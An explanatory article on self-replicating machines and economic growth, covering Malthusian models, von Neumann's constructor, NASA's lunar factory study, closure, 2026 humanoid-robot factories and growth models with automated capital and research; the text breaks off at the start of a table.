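# Self-Replicating Machines and the Malthusian Limits on Economic Output

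## Why land and labour have limited output

A self-replicating system is a set of machines, factories, mines and power plants that together can make a full copy of themselves. Nobody has built one that runs without human workers. The idea interests economists because it bears on what stops an economy from producing more. For most of history the limit was land, and since industrialisation it has been the number of workers, neither of which a factory can make. Machines able to do all work, including building more machines, would remove the limit set by labour, and output would then depend on land, energy, raw materials and the speed of building. There is dispute over how fast such an economy could grow and whether it would run into the kind of limit that the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798.

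### Inputs, output and doubling times

Economists divide the inputs to production, called factors of production, into labour, capital and land. Labour is human work. Capital is what people have made and go on using, such as machines, buildings and roads. Land includes all natural inputs, such as soil, water, sunlight and minerals. Unlike labour and land, capital grows through investment, in which people set aside part of this year's output and build with it. An input that no amount of investment can increase is a fixed factor, and land is the standard example.

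A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The commonest one, for an economy of workers and land, is

Y = A·N^a·W^(1−a)

where Y is output, N the number of workers (here the same as the population), W the amount of land, A the level of technology and a a number between 0 and 1. Doubling workers and land together doubles output. Doubling workers alone multiplies it by 2^a, which for a = 2/3 is about 1.59, so output per worker falls by a fifth. This is what economists mean by diminishing returns. In a competitive economy the exponents are also shares of income: workers receive the fraction a, and landowners receive 1−a as rent.

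Growth compounds, so doubling times are often easier to grasp than percentages. At a continuous growth rate g per year, output doubles every 0.693/g years. At 1 per cent a year, output doubles every 69 years, and at 3 per cent, every 23 years. An economy that doubled yearly would have a continuous growth rate of 69 per cent.

### Malthus's model

Malthus's addition was a rule for population. Dividing output by population gives income per head, y = A·(W/N)^(1−a), which falls as more people share the same land. Suppose there is some level of income at which births just balance deaths. Above it population grows, below it population shrinks. The usual name for this level is subsistence, although Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, points out that it need not be a physical minimum and can differ between countries. Population comes to rest where income equals subsistence,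 s:

N = W·(A/s)^(1/(1−a))

Technology appears in the formula for population. It does not appear in the formula for long-run income, which is simply s.

If a = 2/3 and an invention doubles A, everyone's income doubles at first. More children then survive, so the land per person shrinks. When the population has doubled, income per head is still 1.59 times its old level, and when it has quadrupled, 1.26 times. At eight times the old population, output is 2 × 8^(2/3) = 8 times what it was, and income per head is back to its old level.

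The same algebra gives a growth rate for an economy in which technology improves steadily. Income per head stays constant only if the gain from technology, g_A, offsets the loss from crowding, (1−a) times population growth. Population and output must therefore both grow at g_A/(1−a), or three times as fast as technology if a = 2/3. The derivation doesn't depend on the multiplying input being people, so the same formula would apply to machines on a fixed amount of land.

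Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this account in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because dense populations might themselves cause invention, they needed a source of technological difference that did not depend on population. They used the number of domesticable plant and animal species in each region in prehistory, which influenced how early farming began there. Regions with better technology and better land had markedly denser populations, but their incomes per head did not differ significantly from those of other regions.

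The Black Death in England provides a second test, because it reduced the population but not the land. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, report that between 1410 and 1510 population was about a third below its trend and real wages were more than 50 per cent above normal. By 1750–1800 the average wage had returned to its 1264 level. The formula correctly predicts that wages rise when population falls, but with a = 2/3 it gives a rise of only about 14 per cent. Fewer hours worked may explain part of the gap, since in the estimates used by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, days worked per worker also fell sharply after the plague.

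Bouscasse and colleagues also found that the mechanism worked slowly. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 6 percentage points per decade, and England needed about 170 years to recover half of the population lost to a plague. (Earlier estimates for England range from 107 to 431 years.) At that speed, the population in the worked case above would have reached about six times its old level after seven centuries and would still be climbing towards eight. The Malthusian limit was a long-run tendency, so whole generations could live well above subsistence after a plague or a run of inventions.

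### Why growth sped up

Malthus's model takes technology as given, and Kremer added an explanation of where it comes from. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people go on to use it, so if each person has the same chance of having one, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Technology then grows at a rate c·N, where c measures inventiveness per person, and population, limited by technology, grows at c·N/(1−a), a rate proportional to its own size. This is faster than exponential growth. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would take only 2,000 years in total.

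Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600, and by 2 per cent in the 1960s. Across 37 intervals, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The end of the ice age also created a natural experiment, when rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology, a ranking that would occur by chance one time in 120. Population density mostly followed the same order, from 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World to 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. On Flinders Island the last inhabitants had died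 out. Kremer's calibrated model fits the actual densities less closely, predicting only 0.056 for the Americas.

The evidence from the long time series has held up less well than the evidence from the islands. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found almost no evidence, either in archaeological series based on radiocarbon dates or in the better historical data, that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend, and he thought a single transition was at least as likely.

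The economist David Roodman, whose statistical model appears in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replied in the comments to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Roodman estimates that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of world output has risen with output to the power of about 0.55. The power is 1 in Kremer's simple model, but any power above zero makes growth faster than exponential. But Roodman accepted that the acceleration may have come in episodes. Output in 1820 was already surprisingly high according to his model when fitted to data up to 1700.

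Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had modelled the record as episodes from the start. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) he fitted world output over two million years with a few eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. The average error was under 2 per cent, against 10 per cent for a single accelerating curve. He later gave rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

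| Era | Doubling time of output | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.6% |

The better fit of Hanson's model is weaker evidence than it seems. The model has more free parameters, and its output figures for early times are population estimates in another form, largely the ones that Kremer used and Garfinkel distrusts. Despite these problems, it is clear that growth since 1500 has been far faster than any before it. The data are too poor to determine whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

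Hanson also extrapolated that output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next era outpaces industry by as much as earlier eras outpaced their predecessors. He started from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which his preferred model assigns to a fully developed industrial era but which the world economy has never reached. Starting from the observed 15 years and applying the later essay's speed-ups of 60 to 250 times gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Both estimates are based on three transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human bands, and neither includes an estimate of how quickly anyone could build anything.

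### How land stopped being the limit

Kremer's equation, taken literally, implies that population eventually becomes infinite. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, presumably in jest, predicted that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026. By that date, population growth had been below its 1960s peak for half a century. Production had come to depend much less on land, and people had stopped having more children when their incomes rose.

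Hansen and Prescott explain the change in production with two methods of making the same good. The first, the Malthus technology, uses land, labour and capital, like a family farm. The second uses only labour and capital, like a factory, and is named after Robert Solow, whose 1950s growth model has no land in it. Both methods are available from the beginning, and firms use whichever is profitable. At first factories are too unproductive to cover their costs. But wages and the cost of capital stay flat for centuries in a Malthusian economy, so if factory methods keep improving, however slowly, they must eventually become profitable. Workers and capital then move to the factories. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, less than 1 per cent of them remain in the land-using sector after three generations.

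Output per hour worked in the United Kingdom rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989 while the population grew fivefold, a combination that the Malthusian formula rules out. In the United States, the value of farmland fell from 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9 per cent in 1990. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land in English production dropped from 0.38 before 1760 to 0.15 by 1860, while labour's share of income rose from 45 to 67 per cent. They credit the steam engine, because burning coal made the energy supply less dependent on the land that had fed people and draught animals. Coal is also a natural input, but it came from an underground stock that was far from running out at the time, rather than from a yearly harvest.

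The reason it happened when it did is less clear. In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) applied the two-technology model to England from 1245. They concluded that farming productivity peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which let factory methods catch up. They relied on a productivity series by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Bouscasse and colleagues found an error in that series that produces a false drop in the 1540s, and they estimate that productivity rose steadily from about 1600. Hansen and colleagues maintain that plausible errors in the data would not change the timing, but the long stagnation now looks doubtful.

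The escape also required a change in fertility, which *Malthus to Solow* describes but does not explain. In its model, which uses a pattern from historical data, population growth rises with income until living standards are double the Malthusian level, then declines, and stops at 18 times that level. Oded Galor and David Weil proposed that as technology advances, education pays better, so parents choose to have fewer children and invest more in each. Their work grew into what Galor calls unified growth theory. Kremer lists other possible explanations, including that higher wages increase the income parents give up to spend time raising children.

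### Why labour became the limit

The Solow model shows why investment alone cannot sustain growth, even when land is not a constraint. Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3)·N^(2/3), where K is capital, N is labour, and the exponent 1/3 is roughly capital's share of income in rich countries. With the same workforce, doubling the number of machines raises output by 26 per cent, and having ten times as many only slightly more than doubles it. But wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines, so eventually all new investment goes into replacing old equipment and the capital stock stops growing. A country that permanently doubled the fraction of its income it invests would end up 41 per cent richer, and then growth would stop again.

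The severity of the problem depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If an economy has one unit of each input, equally important and together producing one unit of output, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output about 30-fold when the elasticity is 2. Output then grows almost in proportion to any further increase in machines. When the elasticity is 1, the same hundredfold increase raises output tenfold. When it is 0.5, output does not quite double, however many machines are added, because the scarcer input limits output whenever the elasticity is below 1.

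In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in today's economy at no more than 1. Sustained growth has therefore required technology that makes each worker more productive. In developed countries, such technology has advanced by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution, and capital accumulates as a result of this growth in the effective workforce. Hanson similarly notes that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so even a huge drop in the cost of machinery in any one sector does little for the economy as a whole.

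Labour may also limit technology, since people do the inventing. Kremer's simple model, in which a constant population would keep technology growing at a constant rate, fits the twentieth century badly. The economist Charles Jones proposed a variant in which each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. Steady progress then needs a growing number of researchers, and the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to that of the population. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that this version accounts reasonably well for the general pattern of the past century, in which output growth stopped accelerating at about the time population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. If the number of researchers stopped growing, new ideas would still arrive in Jones's model, but the growth rate of technology would fall towards zero.

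## What counts as a self-replicating machine

Whether a machine can copy itself depends on what its surroundings supply. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, mentions a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. Such a robot would add almost nothing to an economy, while a factory that needed only rock and sunlight could add a great deal. Most real proposals fall in between, starting from bought parts or bars of steel.

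### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study self-replicating machines seriously, in the late 1940s. A common objection was that a machine able to copy itself must contain a complete description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one description in two ways. His design has a constructor, A, which can build any machine from a description of it, and a copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it. If φ(A+B) is the description of both, the whole machine is A + B + φ(A+B), and it replicates in three steps:

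1. The constructor follows the description and builds a new A + B.
2. The copier duplicates the description, giving a second φ(A+B).
3. The machine attaches the second description to the new A + B and switches it on.

The description never has to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it unchanged. Living cells similarly translate DNA into proteins and copy it when they divide, though von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The description can also include another useful device, such as a loom, so that every copy comes with one. Any improvement to the description passes to all later copies.

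Von Neumann sketched a physical self-replicating machine that floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instructions call for that part, throws it back if they don't, and joins the right ones together. For a rigorous proof, he used an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 possible states. The first full implementation, by Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento, did not appear until 1995 and used a slightly modified grid. The machine's body occupies 6,329 squares and its description occupies 145,315. Making one copy takes 63 billion steps.

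The proof shows that machine replication is logically possible. It solves almost none of the engineering problems because, as Freitas and Gilbreath note, the machine in the sea is supplied with fairly sophisticated parts and doesn't have to make them.

### A factory on the Moon

The NASA team spent ten weeks in 1980 designing a factory that would copy itself using lunar soil. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and unpack itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt soil into a floor, and mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it. One part of the factory would separate the soil into chemical elements, another would cast and cut parts, and a third would assemble them into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The factory would then make 100 tons of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

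The team assumed a mass of 100 tons and a replication time of one year. It chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and it chose one year for similar reasons. It then estimated that making 100 tons a year would take 63 to 146 tons of equipment, drawing 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. These estimates are consistent with the assumptions but very loose. Freitas and Gilbreath call the design a proof of principle and its figures crude.

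Self-replication was attractive because it allowed exponential growth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an example from an earlier working group. A 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant and its copies could each make one copy a year, there would be 8,192 plants after thirteen years, and together they could make the million tons in about nine months.

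Growth would be faster still if new machines started work before a whole copy was complete. In the NASA team's calculation, ten working years give 512 factories if each factory builds its replica alone, and about 12,400 if all available machines work together on the next replica. In the second case, growth approaches a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, so the number of factories doubles about every eight months instead of every twelve.

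### Closure

Engineers call the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system provides for itself its closure. Matter closure means the system can obtain every chemical element it needs from its surroundings. Parts closure means it can make every component. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University, adds that it must also make all the tools for making them. A system with energy closure powers its own construction, and one with information closure controls the whole process without outside help. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the lunar design, point out that the system must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

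Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to create a need for other missing parts. If a factory cannot make its own ball bearings, it can add a bearing machine, but it may be unable to make some of that machine's parts. Suppose that each part on the list of those the factory cannot make adds, on average, r new parts to the list. A list of n parts then grows to n + nr + nr² + …, which equals n/(1−r) as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.5 the list doubles, and with r = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If r is 1 or more, the list grows without end. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

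The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory to achieve matter closure. For complete closure, a factory with the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, while the lunar design, simplified to use only 18 elements, would need 45. But every version reached 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might often be cheaper to stop at 90–95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins", meaning light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision instruments.

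The NASA team aimed for 100 per cent closure of materials, parts and energy in its lunar factory, though not necessarily of information. The design included a 7-ton plant for making chips. The team did not demonstrate parts closure, which would have required a list of every screw, spring and bearing in the factory. It offered only a general argument that the factory could make whatever was on such a list. Some accounts give the factory's closure as 90–96 per cent, but Freitas and Merkle explain that this range comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing.

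### Why the last few per cent matter

A factory that makes 96 per cent of itself sounds almost self-replicating. Suppose that each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons of imported parts, and that suppliers can deliver 40 tons a year. Starting from one factory and doubling yearly, there are 16 after four years. The next doubling would take 64 tons of imports, so from then on only ten new factories can open each year. After twenty years there are 176, where full closure would have given more than a million. (Stockpiling the spare imports from the early years would raise the total only to about 200.)

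If closure rises to 99 per cent, each copy needs only 1 ton of imports, and the same 40 tons would support forty new factories a year instead of ten. But forty a year is still a fixed number, so the percentage growth rate still falls towards zero. As long as each copy needs some imports, the number of factories cannot keep growing faster than the supply of those imports. In production-function terms, the elasticity of substitution between the factory and its imported parts is zero, and the imports limit output as land did in Malthus's model.

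A self-replicating system may also have to import human attention. If every new factory needs ten people to supervise it, the number of factories cannot exceed a tenth of the number of supervisors, even if the machines make all their own parts and materials. A gap in information closure therefore brings back the labour limit. How serious this limit is depends on whether each person can supervise more and more machines.

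### Robots, workshops, economies and microbes

The term "self-replication" is used for four different things. The most familiar is a factory in which robots assemble robots from parts made by other firms. The Japanese company Fanuc opened one in January 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, it ran with nobody present for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc expected it to produce $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million five years later with 200. Output per worker would double under those plans, but the factory would be no closer to making its own chips or steel. Robots have been building robots in this way for 45 years without causing exponential growth.

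A machine shop that copies its own tools covers more of the supply chain. Machinists have long observed that a well-equipped shop can make any part of itself, given steel and enough time. William Bradley proposed a remotely operated version in 1980, and Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) replaced the human operator with an AI system. Feynman's "Autofac" is a metal shed one metre across, containing robot arms and machine tools at about a fifth of normal size.

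Feynman started his estimate of its copying time with a human machinist, who would need about a year to build another machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size finish a part in a fifth of the time. Robot arms need no rest, which cuts the time by another factor of four, but they are clumsier than human hands, so he doubled the result. This gives 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. He confirmed the one-year figure with one professional machinist and acknowledged that he might have overlooked some essential machine.

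By weight, the Autofac's inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics. Feynman proposed putting one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic and having a billion after three years, by which time they would make their own steel and electricity. Each would still need a one-kilogram starter pack of parts from outside. With a doubling time of five weeks, half of the billion packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks, at a rate of about 14 million a day. Machines would also ask people for help when they got stuck, so the number of questions per machine would have to fall as fast as the number of machines rose.

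Commenters on the post objected that weight is the wrong measure, because most of the effort in building an Autofac goes into the starter pack. Feynman agreed that the pack's contents are far more valuable per kilogram than steel. His proposal would turn a large supply of electronics into a much larger quantity of steel machinery. This could be useful, but the electronics industry would limit how fast the machinery could be produced.

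An industrial economy makes steel, electronics and the equipment for producing both. Freitas and Zachary asked whether a set of machines can produce all the kinds of parts it consists of, and answered that the economy on Earth clearly can. Every machine in the world came from some combination of existing mines, factories and power plants, with people doing part of the work. A single country usually can't produce all the parts it needs. One commenter on Feynman's post noted that the United States depends on Taiwan and China for electronics. The system can still be smaller than the whole economy, since it doesn't need pianos or a thousand models of car.

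Growth economics requires only this third kind, because an economy's capital can double without any single machine copying itself. A chip plant that makes only chips contributes fully, provided that other plants make its equipment. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar stress this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on how fast automated industry might grow. They think individual robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves, and that an array of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, is more plausible. Many of those machines needn't look like people.

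A lunar factory or an Autofac must do without most of the world's suppliers. The world economy as a whole doesn't have this problem, because it has no outside suppliers, but its machines still need human work to run and reproduce themselves. Full automation means that machines can do every task production needs, at a lower cost than human workers. Under full automation, the existing industrial system would be self-replicating without having to be made smaller.

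The fourth kind is microscopic. Bacteria copy themselves from simple nutrients, some within hours, so self-replication at this scale is physically possible. But bacteria cannot build industrial equipment such as power plants, and no one has developed artificial versions that can produce a wide range of objects. Forethought treats such machines as a possible last stage, after robot factories have taken over physical work, so its argument about ordinary factories does not depend on them.

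### What factory robots do in late 2026

In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou with capacity for 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and publicised it as a place where robots build robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) lists the humanoids' jobs as unstacking and palletising goods, loading, and transport, which they do alongside human staff. None of these jobs involves making a part. Robot arms and automated vehicles also work on the line. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, reports the company's announcement more cautiously, saying that robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. Robots build robots at the plant only in the sense that they already did at Fanuc in 1981, although the new robots are more versatile.

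Freitas and Gilbreath provide a stricter test, a series of milestones for a replicating factory. The factory should first duplicate itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, then do so while also making a useful product, then start from feedstock such as metal bars, and finally start from raw materials alone. Simple mechanical toys passed the first milestone in the 1950s. The Liuzhou plant has not passed it, because it depends on human workers and produces robots rather than another plant.

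Humanoids elsewhere also mostly move things. Eight robots from the company Agibot spent six days in June 2026 loading, unloading and transferring material on a tablet-computer production line in Nanchang, with an accuracy of one millimetre, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). IIoT World gives the success rate as 99.9 per cent over 140 hours. At that rate, a robot making one transfer every 20 seconds would still fail about every five and a half hours, and someone or something would have to deal with the failure. IIoT World also reports that Digit, a robot made by Agility Robotics, handles bearing components at a factory in South Carolina. Digit only carries the components of bearings, which were among the hard-to-make parts on NASA's list of likely imports.

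Trials by carmakers have been small. Assembly Magazine reported in November 2025 that two humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, accumulated 1,250 hours of running time in an 11-month pilot. Eleven months is about 8,000 hours, so the robots were idle most of the time. BMW Group then scheduled a more demanding pilot in Leipzig for summer 2026, in which a wheeled humanoid would work on assembling high-voltage batteries and making components.

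Older kinds of automation do more of the making. Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal parts, and a commenter under Feynman's post described a former employer whose robotic machining cells often ran untouched for more than six hours. Some cells needed frequent attention, though, and the company still needed people after trying for over a decade to automate production fully. People also do at least some of the final checks in robot factories. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing finished humanoids in a workshop in Foshan. These human steps have not prevented mass production, since another Chinese company, PrimeBOT, had made 10,000 humanoids by mid-November, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026).

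Metavert's *Humanoid Robots for Manufacturing*, an unsigned industry overview, puts the boundary between robot and human work at tasks such as fitting wiring harnesses, the bundles of flexible cable inside a car. It says humanoids can insert clips, tighten fasteners and look for defects, while people supervise them and take over in unfamiliar situations. The overview is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the reports from individual factories.

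One obstacle is a shortage of data from real production lines for training the robots. Leo Guo, a general manager at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, said in 2026 that after putting a humanoid into a factory, the company still has to collect data from it. Instrumental's *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* quotes him and a spokesperson for the German company Agile Robots, which is testing its humanoid in its own factories.

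## Growth when machines can build their own workforce

No factory in late 2026 can copy itself without people, so nobody has data on how an economy of such factories would grow. Economists work it out by changing one assumption in an ordinary growth model. They let machines do the work of people, but keep investment and depreciation as before.

### Output in proportion to machines

Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case, in which a machine can replace a worker in any job:

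Y = AK + BL

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, A is the amount each machine produces in a year, and B is the amount each worker produces in a year. (In Malthus's model, A stood for technology in general.) When output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build per year.

Suppose the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, their number grows at the rate

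g = sA − d

This is the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital and reinvestment alone sustains exponential growth. If A is 0.5, a machine takes two years to produce the equivalent of itself. With depreciation of d = 0.05, an economy that reinvests half its output grows at 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.20, or 20 per cent a year, and doubles every 3.5 years. One that reinvests 90 per cent grows at 40 per cent and doubles every 1.7 years. Even if people consumed nothing, the doubling time could not fall below 1.5 years without a higher A.

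Self-replicating machines don't guarantee growth. If A were 0.1 and the economy reinvested a quarter of its output, new machines would replace only half of those that wore out.

In the Solow model, doubling the number of machines raised output by only 26 per cent, and saving more brought a one-off gain. In the AK model, output per machine stays the same however many machines there are, so saving more raises the growth rate permanently. In the example, raising the saving rate s from 0.25 to 0.5 increases growth from 7.5 to 20 per cent a year.

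People can keep working in the AK economy without producing less, but their share of total output becomes tiny. If they produce 60 per cent of output at the start and their own output stays constant, their share falls below 5 per cent after the machines' output has doubled five times.

### When robots become worth building

Most machines cannot replace a worker, since a lathe does not do the job of a lathe operator. Trammell and Korinek therefore also consider an economy that divides its capital between ordinary equipment and robots that work as people do. In slightly different notation,

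Y = T·E^α·(L + R/p)^(1−α)

where T is technology, E the value of equipment, R the value of robots, p the price of a robot that can replace one worker, and α the share of income that goes to equipment. At first nobody builds robots, so E is the whole capital stock K.

An investor with a dollar to spend can buy equipment, which adds αY/K to yearly output, or a fraction 1/p of a robot. A whole robot adds as much as a worker does, (1−α)Y/L, which is also the wage. Robots are the better investment once

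K/L > p·α/(1−α)

With α = 1/3, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. *Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. At those values it would pay to build a robot costing up to about $850,000 if it could do everything an average worker does, lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run, but no such robot exists.

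The condition can also be met without robots getting cheaper, because technological progress raises both wages and capital per worker. Suppose a robot able to do every job always cost $10 million. Capital per worker would have to reach $5 million, which would take about 120 years at 2 per cent growth a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. The idea that high wages encourage automation goes back at least to the economic historian John Habakkuk in 1962, and Hanson applied it in 2001 to machines that can do every job.

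Beyond the threshold, investors add equipment and robots in a fixed proportion. The workforce grows along with the equipment, so diminishing returns disappear and the equation reduces to Y = AK + BL.

Growth would still be slow at first if rising wages alone had brought the economy to this point. At the threshold, A equals the return on ordinary equipment, αY/K. With US output of $29 trillion, that is about 0.14, and an economy that reinvested half its output would grow by only 2 per cent a year through accumulation. But by the same formula, an eightfold fall in the price of robots, to about $106,000 per worker replaced, would quadruple A to about 0.55 and produce roughly the growth rates in the first example.

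*Explosive growth from AI automation* performs a similar calculation for AI workers, again assuming no technological progress. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of income saved. The estimated cost is $15,000, the price of enough computing hardware to match a common estimate of the human brain's computing rate. At that cost, the required saving rate is 20 per cent, which is normal for Western countries. However, the estimate excludes a robot body and assumes software as efficient as the brain. If a worker cost $50,000 in total, the required saving rate would be 46 per cent. Hanson's 2001 model gave a comparable result, with growth of 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence and around 40 per cent after it.

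### An economy that automates only its capital goods

The number of machines can grow fast if machines can make capital goods, meaning machines, buildings and the materials for both. They do not also need to be able to cut hair or teach children.

Suppose machines can build other machines by themselves, but making consumer goods still requires both machines and people. Output of consumer goods is C = M^(1/3)·L^(2/3), where M is the number of machines in consumer industries. If half of all machines make other machines, and A and d are as before, the stock of machines still grows by 20 per cent a year. Consumption grows at a third of that rate, 6.7 per cent, and doubles about every 10 years instead of every 3.5. If people and machines are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, consumption soon depends almost entirely on how productive people are.

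In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, the economists Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee (2021) work out how productive robots must be to sustain growth. In their introductory example, building a robot takes machines and at least half as much work as one person supplies, however many machines are used. Each robot can do the work of ν people. If ν is 0.5 or less, building a robot uses at least as much work as the robot supplies, so nobody builds them. Long-run growth is then zero, and labour keeps half of all income.

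If ν is above 0.5, robots can replace themselves and have time left over. At ν = 0.6, making one robot takes at least 0.83 of a robot's work, so it takes at least six robots to free one for other work. At ν = 1, it takes at least two. The same arithmetic applies to a factory's list of missing parts. Robots can therefore be considerably worse than people and still sustain growth, though they will be expensive.

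Ray and Mookherjee proved that, in general, if robots pass this test and some households are patient enough to keep saving, income per head grows without limit even if technology never improves. Robots always pass if machines can easily replace human labor in making robots, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more. The main theorem assumes that robots could do every task at some cost. Growth alone needs a weaker assumption, that automation is feasible for one type of capital good in an essential industry and for the robots that go into making it.

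This makes the industries that produce robots and computers a natural place to look for early signs of a growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek report that one of them, in work in progress, has examined those supply chains and found little evidence of one. Data up to 2025 also show no rise in overall growth and no sign that capital has become a close substitute for labour. This evidence is of little use for predicting the more distant future, because the theory predicts a change only after machines can do most of the work.

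### Growth that speeds up

When A is constant, growth is exponential. If better designs let each machine build more machines per year, the growth rate rises. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that "double their numbers in year one, triple their numbers in year two".

A modest rate of improvement can have a large effect. If A rises by 3 per cent a year in the economy that starts with A = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it doubles after 23 years, and growth rises from 20 to 45 per cent a year. The stock of machines is then about 1,300 times its original size, compared with about 100 times if A had stayed constant.

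Inventors would also have more reason to work on A. Inventions that make workers more productive tend to be the most profitable while labour is the scarce input, but when machines do most of the work, making machines more productive pays better.

In this example technology improves at a constant 3 per cent, so growth accelerates, but output is finite at every date. If a larger economy also improved its technology faster, growth could become hyperbolic, like population growth in Kremer's model. Output would then approach infinity at a finite date, though some limit would stop it before then. Whether growth would follow such a path for a time depends on what happens when machines do the research.

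### Machines that do research

Jones's theory, in which further progress takes ever more research, has two parameters. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling the level of technology divides the rate by 2^β, because people find the easier ideas first. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of effort produces in the long run.

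Suppose AI systems do all research while production still needs people. Doubling technology then doubles output, so the economy can support twice as many research machines. If r = 1/3, the next doubling of technology needs eight times the research effort, so progress slows. If r = 1, it needs twice the effort, which the additional machines supply, so progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

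Estimates of r differ greatly between fields. For the whole US economy, Trammell and Korinek take a figure of about 1/3 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They also cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers declined as research employed a larger share of the population. Without that decline, r would be about 3/5. This figure is more relevant to AI, because a company can run many copies of its best system. In semiconductors, r may be about 5, because the research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips.

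Estimates for software centre near 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) examined five areas and found the best data in computer chess. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's newer estimates for AI research. The latest figure, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), concerns how much research AI systems do per unit of computing.

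| Field | Returns to research effort, r |
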